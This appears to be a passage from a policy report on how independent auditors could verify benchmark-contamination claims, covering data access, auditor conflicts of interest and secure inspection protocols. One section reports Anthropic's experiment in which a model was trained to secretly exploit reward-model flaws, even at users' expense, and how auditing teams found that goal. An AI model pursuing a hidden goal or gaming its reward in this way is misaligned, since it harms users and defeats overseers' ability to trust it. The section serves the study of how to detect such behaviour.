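| Synthetic data | The output, the prompts, the starting examples and the name of the generating model | Problems that someone generated from a test set |
| Vendor data | The files as delivered, and the instructions to the vendor | Questions that contractors borrowed |
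| User data | Any conversations or API requests used in training | Questions that outside evaluators submitted |
| Filters and logs | The code, its settings, the benchmark files it searched for, and a record of each removal | Whether the filter worked as described |

The filtered data matters more than the raw data, because it is what the model learned from. Raw data is useful mainly for testing the filter. If the raw text contained 300 copies of test problems and the log lists only 280 removals, the auditor knows to look for the other 20. A sample of the raw data may be enough to test the filter, which would help because a developer's raw crawl can be many times larger than what it keeps.

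The filter's code matters because ordinary mistakes can make a filter fail. The first version of AI2's filter for Olmo 3 missed SQuAD v2 because of a preprocessing error and mishandled DROP, whose short questions refer to longer passages. AI2 found both problems and published the corrected settings. A developer that had not noticed the SQuAD error would have reported in good faith that it had filtered for SQuAD. An auditor can catch such errors by running the filter on a few test questions that should trigger it.

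A good removal log would also save the auditor a lot of time. MeditronFO's pipeline records each removed sample along with the benchmark text it matched. An auditor could read a few hundred of those pairs to see how the developer distinguishes copied text from coincidental matches, which is much harder to learn from a description of the method.

Sometimes a data source appears only in the code. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that one of NVIDIA's published reinforcement learning datasets had placeholder rows for material from two other collections, and that a separate script fetched the missing text. A search of the stored dataset would have missed that text. The researchers were working from public documents, and NVIDIA had published the script, so nothing suggests concealment. But a private pipeline could easily have the same structure, and an auditor who had the data but not the code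 might never know that text was missing.

Synthetic data is harder to audit because the developer may hold the prompts and the output, but the model that generated the data often belongs to another company and may have memorised the benchmark. In the releases that Adhikesaven and colleagues traced, between 75% and 82% of the dependencies came from outside the developer's organisation, and some chains of dependencies were eight steps long. The researchers first spent many hours tracing a single model by hand, but gave up on getting a reasonably complete answer. In several cases, their software found dependencies that the model's developers had not known about.

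It would be unreasonable to expect an auditor to follow every chain to its end, and checking for contamination mostly doesn't require it. If another company's model reproduced a test question, the question is in the developer's synthetic data, where the auditor can search for it. The upstream records would help most with test questions that someone rewrote so heavily that the text no longer matches.

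User data is sensitive for a different reason, because people did not expect an auditor to read what they wrote to a chatbot. But the auditor only needs to know whether the data contains any of 5,000 known problems, and the developer could run that search without showing the auditor any conversation that doesn't match.

### Why checking the pretraining data is not enough

A developer could thoroughly search all of its pretraining data (by far the largest part of the corpus), publish the results, and still miss the leak that raised its score the most, because that leak may be in another part of the corpus.

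Benchmark material often gets into the later stages of training. All 20,671 samples that NVIDIA removed for Nemotron 3.5 were in post-training data, with 14,793 in fine-tuning and 5,878 in reinforcement learning. They matched questions from 22 of the 30 benchmarks NVIDIA checked. The Rufus-Air team removed 4,187 examples from a fine-tuning mix of about nine million, ran the same check on each set of reinforcement learning prompts, and warned that every stage carries the same residual risk. A search confined to pretraining data would have found none of the cases these developers caught.

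Developers sometimes use benchmark material in the later stages of training on purpose. According to Adhikesaven and colleagues, NVIDIA trained Nemotron-3-Super with reinforcement learning on data derived from SWE-bench Verified, then reported SWE-bench Verified as a headline result. The researchers caution that such links are often not direct leaks of a test set, and the derived data may have differed a good deal from the test itself. Still, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade team took care to exclude the same benchmark's repositories, and a reader of the scores would have had no reason to suspect that the two teams had treated it in opposite ways.

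Data seen late in training may also influence the model more. AI2 concentrated its filtering for Olmo 3 on mid-training and on a later stage that drew on the same data, citing evidence that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. That is a sensible use of a limited budget, but early leaks can still matter.

In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the pretraining of four small open models on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, they put five copies of two test sets, GSM8K and the coding benchmark MBPP, into the first two billion tokens. The contaminated models' scores jumped at first, but their advantage had almost disappeared by the end of the run. An evaluator who tested the models then would probably have called the leak harmless.

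The researchers then gave the clean and contaminated models the same further training, with no test questions in it, and the gap came back. After fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the contaminated models were ahead by more than two percentage points in nearly every comparison, and by about four in one. Fine-tuning raised scores only on the leaked benchmarks, but reinforcement learning also raised them on similar benchmarks that had not leaked, so some of the gain from reinforcement learning may have been real skill.

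Schaeffer and colleagues' results partly conflict with this. When they fine-tuned models that had seen more than 10 copies of the MATH test set, the models got worse at predicting the test solutions. They point out that they had added the test questions during pretraining, while Kocyigit had added them during continued pretraining. The models were also tiny in one study and small in the other, with at most four billion parameters. Nobody has shown how large these effects are in a leading model, but a developer clearly can't dismiss a leak in one stage by pointing to later training.

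An auditor without access to the training data would have the most trouble detecting contamination from the reinforcement learning stage of training. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that existing methods that use a model's behavior to detect contamination are close to random guessing for this stage. The paper proposes a method that does better, but an auditor who can search the list of training tasks doesn't need to infer what was in it.

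### How two access frameworks treat training data

Two proposals from January 2026 define levels of access for outside assessors. Both are about safety rather than benchmark scores, but a contamination auditor could use their vocabulary when negotiating with a developer.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. They resemble the "limited" and "reasonable" assurance that accountants give.

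- **AAL-1, limited assurance,** takes from a few weeks to a few months. The auditor can query the model and reads a limited amount of non-public information, but largely takes the company's statements at face value.
- **AAL-2, moderate assurance,** takes months or longer. The auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, including internal documents and interviews, and assumes that the parts it samples are representative.
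- **AAL-3, high assurance,** lasts several years. The auditor has full access to the models and the authority to examine any system, process or decision.
- **AAL-4, very high assurance,** is continuous, and its methods should detect a company that is actively trying to deceive the auditor.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure for several kinds of information, including training data. The table lists, for each level in the two frameworks, what the auditor could see of the training data and the strongest statement about MATH that this could reasonably support.

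| Level | Access to training data | Strongest contamination claim |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Attestations about training processes | The developer states that it filtered for MATH |
| AAL-2 | Subsets of training data, samples of training logs | The auditor found at most so many MATH problems in the parts it searched |
| AAL-3 | The training data, with detailed logs | The full claim, unless the developer hid data in a sophisticated way |
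| AAL-4 | The ability to inspect training data, with tamper-evident logs and checks on hardware | The full claim, even if the developer tried to cheat |
| Minimal disclosure | Excluded topics and websites, included dual-use topics, subjects covered in fine-tuning | The developer says it excluded certain sites that host MATH |
| Substantial disclosure | The share of dual-use material, how much got past filters, and how it varies by language and type of data | Almost nothing more |
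| Comprehensive disclosure | Detailed composition, how the developer selected and generated data, and controlled querying of datasets | The full claim, if the queries reach every stage and can find reworded text |

Charnock and colleagues' middle level, "substantial" disclosure, is of little use here because they designed it for a different question. It includes the amount of dual-use material in the training data, meaning information that could help with both legitimate work and, say, a biological weapon. Knowing that amount would help an evaluator judge whether a model might have learned dangerous biology, but not whether the data contained problems from the MATH benchmark. A contamination auditor who accepted this level as a compromise would give up nearly everything the audit needs, because controlled querying is available only at the highest level.

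AAL-2 has a similar problem. Assuming that a sample is representative may be reasonable when an auditor checks whether staff follow a release procedure, but leaked test questions tend to sit in a few places, and a random sample could easily miss them, as with METR's sample of rollouts. A "subset" could also be all of the reinforcement learning tasks and none of the pretraining data, which would support a firm conclusion about one stage. If a developer will only release part of its data, the auditor should ask for complete stages.

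A developer could also exploit a small inconsistency in Brundage and colleagues' paper. Its summary of AAL-3 includes the training data, but its separate list of the kinds of access a company might provide mentions only "training data summaries". This is probably an oversight, since the list is explicitly incomplete, but an auditor should cite the levels rather than the list.

Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 achievable today, although the table may make it look as if nobody can audit the full MATH claim for now. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year.

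But much of that cost comes from work a contamination audit could do without. An AAL-3 auditor examines a whole company for years, including its security, internal use of models and decision-making. An auditor checking the MATH claim needs the same access to training data, but only for one model and perhaps for a few weeks. This narrower audit would not qualify as AAL-3, because the auditor would know much less about whether the company was hiding something. It could still provide good evidence that the company had not made an honest mistake, and would probably cost much less than several million dollars a year.

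### How much difference seeing the data makes

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment on auditors' access. The researchers trained a model to pursue the secret goal of exploiting flaws in reward models, the systems that often score answers in reinforcement learning. They taught it about a set of supposed flaws, partly through synthetic documents in its training data, and trained it to exploit them even when this made its answers worse for users.

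Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the goal was. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the goal. The fourth, which could only query the model much as a customer would, did not.

This is some evidence for giving auditors more access, but it comes from a small experiment with one model and four teams. The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so we can't tell how much the data contributed. Anthropic also had no reason to hide anything from them, while a developer whose headline score is in doubt might.

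More access does not always help. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI investigator used different tools to look for hidden behaviors in a range of models. Tools that read a model's internal activity raised the average success rate on one group of models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made almost no difference on another. The best tools that only questioned the model outperformed all of them. Looking inside a model may therefore help an auditor understand its behavior less than expected. This result may not apply to a contamination auditor, who wants to examine the training data rather than the model.

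The contamination auditor's job is easier than that of Anthropic's teams in one important respect. Those teams had to find a goal without knowing what it was, and the documents that revealed it could have been about anything. Someone auditing the MATH claim already has the 5,000 problems and, given the training data, can search for them, though rewording can still make them difficult to find. Seeing the data therefore probably helps more with detecting contamination than with finding hidden goals.

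An auditor who can't look a document up in the training data has to test the model for traces of it, and such tests are still weak even in good conditions. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compared versions of a small OLMo 2 model that had and had not trained on particular documents. Most of the trace survived post-training. But given one document that the model had seen once and one that it had not seen, the test would pick the right one only about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

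Methods that don't require access to the training data are becoming more efficient. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) describe a method that needs about a third as many queries as a simpler approach, and they have tried it on closed commercial models. Such a test might help an auditor decide which benchmarks to search for first.

The auditor should also ask for ordinary access to the model, because the data alone can't show how much a leak raised the score. If the search finds 40 MATH problems in the corpus, the auditor can compare the model's results on those 40 with its results on the other 4,960. The comparison would be imperfect, since problems that circulate widely online may be easier or more familiar in style. Kocyigit and Yildirim could compare their models with clean copies, which a commercial developer almost certainly won't have. An auditor could instead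 write new versions of the leaked problems, matched for difficulty, and see whether the model still solves them.

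## Choosing an auditor who is independent

The example claim about Model X allows for at most 50 leaked MATH problems. Suppose a search finds 40 obvious copies and 20 training problems that may be reworded test problems. If the auditor counts more than ten of those 20 as leaked, the developer's claim is false. The developer would prefer a lenient auditor and a rival a harsh one, and the public can't check the 20 problems themselves. The auditor should therefore have no stake in the developer, its rivals or the benchmark.

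### Stakes in the developer, its rivals and the benchmark

The most obvious stake in a developer is owning part of it. According to Brundage and colleagues, many experts on frontier AI hold equity in the companies that build it. A former OpenAI engineer who still has shares could lose money by reporting that the company's headline score is inflated. The engineer may not be able to sell them first, because shares in private companies are hard to sell quickly.

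An auditor can depend on a company for access and computing resources even if it holds no shares in the company and takes no fee. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, METR said that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had given it non-public access and compute credits for its research. An evaluator that needs the same company's help for its next project has a reason to stay on good terms with it, though this doesn't mean that METR softened any findings. OpenAI's current arrangement with Transluce involves no fee, but that doesn't remove this reason.

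An auditor with a stake in a rival has the opposite incentive. A Google employee who audited OpenAI's data would have a reason to count all 20 doubtful problems, and would also learn a lot about how OpenAI trains its models. AI2 is a less extreme case. Its researchers would be good at this work, since they have published more about filtering out test questions than most companies have, but AI2 also trains its own models and reports their scores on many of the same benchmarks.

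The bias of an auditor with a stake in the benchmark is harder to predict. The owner of a popular benchmark might want to find little contamination, because people are less likely to use a test whose answers have leaked, but an owner promoting a new version might want to find a lot in the old one.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024 the research organization Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems written with the help of more than 60 mathematicians. In December OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored 25.2% on it, up from a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's funding at about the same time, but did not explain what OpenAI had received in return.

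Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed in January 2025 that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the benchmark's problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would get only the problems. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the benchmark was announced in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3.

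Many of the mathematicians who contributed to FrontierMath did not know that OpenAI had funded it. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the post that drew attention to the issue, describes how they signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to email about the problems, to prevent leaks. Most of them apparently assumed that only Epoch AI would have the questions. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, covered the criticism that followed.

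There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, and Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to. But a verbal agreement is again just the developer's word. The 50 held-back solutions are a better safeguard, because a model that had memorised the other 250 should do worse on those 50. However, 50 is a small sample. If a model's true success rate were 25% on both sets, the two scores would often differ by six or seven points by chance, so only a gap of about 13 points or more would be strong evidence of a problem.

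Epoch AI would be a poor choice to audit OpenAI's training data for FrontierMath, however honest its staff are, because OpenAI owns the test and has commissioned further problems from Epoch AI. OpenAI's ownership also affects audits of other companies. Under the terms Epoch AI described, it can't share the questions without OpenAI's written permission, so an auditor who wanted to search Google's training data for them would need the consent of OpenAI, a competitor of Google.

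Hard benchmarks are expensive to make, and Epoch AI says it approached several potential funders before partnering with OpenAI. The funding would have done much less damage if Epoch AI had disclosed both it and OpenAI's access when announcing the benchmark.

### What changed after Arthur Andersen

Financial auditing has the same basic problem, because companies choose and pay their own auditors. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, soon after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years.

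Andersen's staff had destroyed Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. It gave up auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then there was almost no firm left. Andersen had risked thousands of other clients and a reputation built over nearly 90 years by being lenient with one client, and that risk was not enough to make it careful.

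The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars audit firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and requires the partners who lead and review an audit to leave that client after five years. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can fine them or stop them from auditing public companies. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted to make companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt this, and it left companies paying their own auditors.

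The limit on consulting would carry over easily. A firm that sold a developer a decontamination filter shouldn't later audit whether the filter worked. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes a similar point about evaluators who help design the safety controls they review. Desai also complains that the White House accord of September 2026 calls for independent assessments without defining independence. The complaint is fair, although Desai's firm sells accredited assessments and would probably benefit from stricter rules.

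Rotating auditors matters more when they stay for a long time. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes the legal scholar Lilian Edwards, who called embedding auditors among a company's employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, worries that auditors who go to staff drinks every Friday will find it hard to criticize their friends. The danger is smaller for a contamination audit, which might last only a few weeks, but it would grow if the same people came back for every new model.

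AI has no equivalent of the PCAOB. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create one that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could inspect an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and having them repeat the work.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their auditors. Factories there with high pollution potential had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant normally hired its own auditor, who had to visit three times and measure air and water pollution.

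This system already had some sensible rules. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

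The experiment included all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers worked with the regulator to change four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
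- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat readings.

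The new system made such false reports about 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one. This suggests that the new system changed how auditors behaved, rather than simply attracting more honest ones.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, reduced their water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Part of the estimated drop also came from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

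Because the experiment made all four changes at once, it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, so that pay probably helped. The researchers argue that the changes also depend on one another. Without repeat checks, for instance, auditors could keep the higher fee and continue to invent readings.

Gujarat barred plants from using the same audit firm for more than three years, but false reporting was still widespread. An auditor that must leave one plant after three years still wants other plants to hire it, and a reputation for leniency helps. Rotation alone would probably do little for AI audits either.

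### What a small market could copy

In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms were available for the 473 plants. Frontier AI has a handful of developers and not many more organizations that could audit them, so some of the reforms would suit it better than others.

Repeat checks are the easiest to copy, and may work better for training data than for pollution. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, but a saved copy of a corpus doesn't change, so a second team that runs the same search should get the same matches. The second team could also judge a random sample of the doubtful cases without seeing the first team's answers. Readers should be told if the teams disagree, for example if one counts five of the 20 possible rewordings and the other counts 15. The colleges that checked the readings in Gujarat were not allowed to audit those plants. The second team should likewise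 not compete with the first for the same contracts, or expect the first team to check its work next year.

Central payment also looks practical. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the first money coming from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. The forum could help collect contributions, but it would be a poor choice to decide who gets them. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says the forum's members use outside assessment "where appropriate", which leaves the decision with them. Contributions should be compulsory once a company has joined, or a developer could respond to a bad result by withdrawing its money.

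Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, regulators and business customers, but think there is too little evidence to recommend one. They see insurers as natural employers of safety auditors, because insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk. This argument is weaker for contamination, since an insurer would rarely have to pay out over an inflated maths score. Businesses that choose models partly by their scores have a more direct interest in detecting it.

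Random assignment would be harder to copy. If two of four qualified auditors have conflicts, only two are left to draw from. But much of the benefit comes from the developer not choosing the auditor, and an outside body could choose even from a short list. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. A training corpus with dozens of sources seems similar, so an assignment might last two or three years.

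Paying auditors a bonus for accuracy is the riskiest part to copy. In such a small field, two teams would know each other well and could agree on the doubtful cases in advance so that both collect the bonus. A flat fee that covers the full cost of the work would be a safer start.

### Comparing the candidates

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialized safety evaluators had only a few hundred full-time staff in total. Contamination auditors could come from a wider group, though each kind of candidate has some weakness.

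| Candidate | Skill | Main conflict | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting and assurance firms | Good at checking records, less used to training data | May sell other services to the developer or its rivals | Large, with few AI specialists |
| Nonprofit evaluators | Know AI models well and have worked inside developers | Need future access, and sometimes compute credits | Small: METR had roughly 21–50 staff and Apollo 15–20 |
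| Universities | Have published much of the research on contamination | Research funding, and students who want jobs at developers | Many people, but mostly part-time |
| Government institutes | Varies by country | May favor domestic companies | The UK institute had over 100 technical staff, the US one far fewer |
| Benchmark owners | Know the questions best | Want people to keep using the benchmark, and may take developers' money | Usually small |

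An accounting firm would be good at checking whether a developer had handed over all its records, but might struggle to tell a reworded maths problem from one that is only similar. Desai, who comes from the assurance profession, accepts that neither assurance professionals nor technical evaluators are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

The nonprofits have more of the technical skill but very few people. Apollo has assigned six staff, about a third of its workforce in that January estimate, to its four-month assessment at OpenAI. It would have trouble taking on regular contamination audits of several developers as well.

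Government institutes don't need a developer's fees, and some could probably insist on access more effectively than a nonprofit could. But a government that wants its own country's companies to win may be reluctant to announce that their scores are inflated. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a program that the US standards agency NIST launched in July to test models on data meant to stay out of every model's training set. This could reduce the need for audits in future, but it can't show whether existing scores on public benchmarks are trustworthy. NIST would also have a benchmark owner's conflict of interest if someone asked it to audit a developer's data for NIST's own tests.

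A mixed team looks better than any single candidate. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists for parts of it. For the MATH claim, a university group or a nonprofit could lead, and an accounting firm could check the records. The benchmark's creators could supply the questions and explain what makes two problems equivalent, but they shouldn't decide the doubtful cases.

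### AEF-1 and other safeguards

AEF-1, published in 2025, is the first standard for outside evaluations of frontier AI. The AI Evaluator Forum recommends it as a baseline for contracts between evaluators and developers. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, payment should not depend on the results, and evaluators must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Evaluators should also be free to choose their own methods and measures. The standard also covers disclosure of who carried out an evaluation, what it included, and what limits applied to access and publication.

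These conditions would have prevented the worst part of the FrontierMath affair, because Epoch AI would have had to disclose OpenAI's funding before anyone relied on the results. They offer less protection when an evaluator depends on a developer and discloses it. People from METR, Transluce and Epoch AI also helped write the standard, so evaluators have largely written their own rules. It is hard to see who else would have written them in such a young field, but their role strengthens the case for an outside inspector.

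Brundage and colleagues also propose that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit, and that everyone else on the team disclose any they hold. They call for public registers of conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers in either direction. They also recommend standard contracts, which would make it harder for a developer to shop around for the most accommodating auditor.

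They also want to limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one client, but frontier AI may have too few companies for the limits used in other fields, typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor paid the same amount by every client would need at least seven clients to stay under 15%, and at least ten to meet the 10% limit. The researchers accept that AI may need a higher limit, though auditors could also take on other kinds of work. A common fund would largely avoid the problem if no single developer could cut off an auditor's funding.

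The researchers wanted to see progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce is one alternative, but an auditor that works for free needs a donor, and donors can also have interests in AI companies.

### Would strict rules leave anyone competent?

These rules may seem to exclude everyone who knows how to do the work. Most of the people who best understand a leading developer's training data have worked for one, and many still own shares. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because only an expert in a role can audit it. Such a team would be very hard to assemble without former employees.

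This is a serious problem for an audit of a whole company, but less so for a contamination audit, which needs far fewer roles. Searching a huge collection of text is difficult, but people at universities and search companies also do it, as do people who work on open datasets. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, including graduate students, to increase the number of auditors without a stake in the result.

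A former employee might still have useful inside knowledge, such as that a developer kept its vendor data in a separate system. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task where a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people. The former employee could explain how the developer stores its data, while someone with no shares in the developer decided which matches counted. The lead auditor could become a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings might help, since research on financial audits suggests that signatures improve results.

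The Gujarat experiment also gives some reason to think that auditors who are not fully independent can do useful work, since some audit firms reported more truthfully under the new rules even while other plants still chose and paid them.

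## Setting the terms of access: secure rooms, remote queries and confidentiality

A developer is unlikely to hand over a copy of its training corpus, even to an independent auditor. The corpus is valuable to rivals, it may contain users' conversations, and the developer can't take back a copy that leaks. The corpus may also be too big to move easily. The data OpenAI has made available to newspapers suing it totals several hundred terabytes.

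The auditor will therefore probably have to search the data where the developer keeps it. Lawyers in copyright suits have done this in a locked room. In a small pilot, an evaluator sent in a program and got back a summary. Both methods could work for a contamination audit, though each gives the developer more control over the audit than a developer should have.

### From access to models to access to data

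Secure rooms and remote queries are both examples of structured access, which means controlled use of a model or dataset without handing over a copy. Toby Shevlane set out the idea for models in *Structured access* (2022). A developer can run a model on its own servers and let people use it through an interface, rather than publishing it or keeping it entirely private. The developer can then limit what users do and cut off anyone who misuses the model.

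An interface built for customers may be of little use to researchers. In *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (2023), Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager compared what outside researchers need with what developers' interfaces offered, and found the interfaces too limited for much of this work. Black-box access only lets an auditor send a model inputs and read its outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors also need to look inside the model and at information about how the developer built it, including the training data. They thought technical, physical and legal safeguards could keep the risk of leaks low. EleutherAI, the nonprofit that hosted the data in the pilot, cites their paper to explain why black-box testing is not enough.

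The idea needs some adjustment for datasets, because a search that returns matching documents gives away part of the dataset, while a model's answer to a question reveals very little about its weights. An interface to training data therefore has to restrict what it returns as well as who can query it. A contamination auditor doesn't need it to return much. For the MATH claim, the auditor needs a count of the leaked problems and enough text to judge the doubtful ones.

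### The locked room in the copyright cases

In September 2024 OpenAI agreed to let representatives of several authors who were suing it, including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, inspect its training data at its San Francisco headquarters. According to Futurism, this was the first time the company had let outsiders see the data.

A more detailed protocol followed in the suit brought by The New York Times and other newspapers. A magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved it on October 4, 2024 (*Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol*, 2024). The plaintiffs would work in a secure room, on a laptop connected to a computer that held the data. OpenAI also had to give them a directory of the data in advance.

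| Matter | Rule in the New York Times case | Would it suit a contamination audit? |
|---|---|---|
| People | Plaintiffs name everyone five business days ahead; each person signs a confidentiality agreement, shows photo identification and signs a daily log | Yes |
| Hours | 8:30 to 5:00 on business days; OpenAI makes a reasonable effort to let searches run around the clock | Yes, if long searches really can run overnight |
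| Tools | OpenAI supplies search tools; plaintiffs can request others, normally seven days ahead, and OpenAI can't unreasonably refuse | Too slow for an auditor who needs to fix a search the same day |
| Notes | Plaintiffs may record hits, match scores and file names, but can't copy the training text or encrypt their notes | Good for counting, awkward for doubtful cases |
| Supervision | OpenAI may watch from outside the room, only to prevent copying | Yes |
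| Extracts | Plaintiffs may request limited portions; OpenAI has seven business days to supply them or object | Fine for a few extracts |

Microsoft accepted nearly identical rules for data used in post-training in the same court's *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025). Anthropic and a group of authors proposed their own version in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* (2025). Anthropic's computer would have no internet connection and would come with Python and four common packages for handling data and text. Those would be enough to look for exact copies of test questions in a modest dataset. An auditor looking for reworded questions in a large dataset would need much more computing power and better software, although Anthropic agreed to install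 other search tools on reasonable request.

These agreements are useful precedents because they show that developers can let hostile outsiders search their training data without handing it over. If OpenAI can admit lawyers trying to prove that it broke the law, it can presumably admit an auditor to count the maths benchmark problems in its data. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes a court order that went further and required an AI developer to produce training data, with a security protocol filed under seal. An auditor doesn't need to be given the data, and would take on a serious security risk by accepting it.

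### What went wrong in the New York Times case

The inspection started badly. In a joint letter to the judge in November 2024, News Plaintiffs and OpenAI gave very different accounts of it. (The newspapers call themselves the "News Plaintiffs" in court papers.)

The newspapers counted nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, some of which blocked their access to the data for hours. They complained that OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and had shut down searches that were still running. Their lawyers and experts had already spent 27 person-days on the inspection and found millions of the newspapers' works, but were "nowhere near done".

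OpenAI replied that the newspapers' consultants had probably caused the disruptions by overwhelming the file system with badly formed searches. It said the disruptions stopped once the consultants followed basic advice about managing resources. It said it had installed hundreds of tools for them, but that they had also requested software for geospatial and audio data, and software that did not exist. It also said the data had been available since early June, and that the newspapers had spent months negotiating a protocol that ended up much the same as OpenAI's first offer.

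It is hard to tell from the letter who was mostly at fault, but an auditor could avoid several of these problems. It could test its searches on a small sample before running them on the full data, and both sides could agree on the software before the inspection starts. A standard protocol, based on those courts have already approved, might also save months of negotiation.

On November 14, OpenAI's engineers erased data from one of the two virtual machines (simulated computers) that it had provided for the searches. *NYT To OpenAI* (Karpan, 2024) reports that the newspapers said they had lost a week's worth of search results and called the erasure accidental. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder*, the recovered data was too incomplete to show how OpenAI had used their articles, and the newspapers had to redo weeks of work.

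OpenAI's lawyers denied that the company had deleted any evidence. In a reply quoted in *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit (updated)*, they wrote that a configuration change the newspapers requested had removed "the folder structure and some file names" from a drive meant for temporary storage.

Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the loss would be serious in a contamination audit, because the folder might be the only indication of whether a MATH problem came from a web page in the pretraining data or from a list of reinforcement learning tasks. An auditor should copy its search logs to a separate machine every day, and the developer should not change the auditor's workspace without written agreement on what will change.

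In July 2026 the newspapers asked the court to sanction OpenAI, partly over what it had told the court about its ability to search its own data. In their motion, News Plaintiffs (2026) point out that OpenAI said in September 2024 that it did "not currently have tools" to search the training datasets efficiently. They allege that OpenAI had already searched for their content, and that they learned this only when an OpenAI witness testified for a second time in April 2026.

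Much of that testimony is blacked out in the public version of the motion, which presents only one side's argument. OpenAI did not immediately respond when asked about it, according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). The wider case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling in early November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

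An auditor should ask at the start what search tools the developer has and what searches it has already run. A developer that says it decontaminated its data can't plausibly claim that it has no way to search for benchmark questions.

The newspapers could also go to a judge when they disagreed with OpenAI, and by their own count they had filed at least 14 motions by July 2026. In a voluntary audit, the auditor has only the contract to rely on, so it should name someone who can settle disputes quickly.

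### Sending in a program instead of a person

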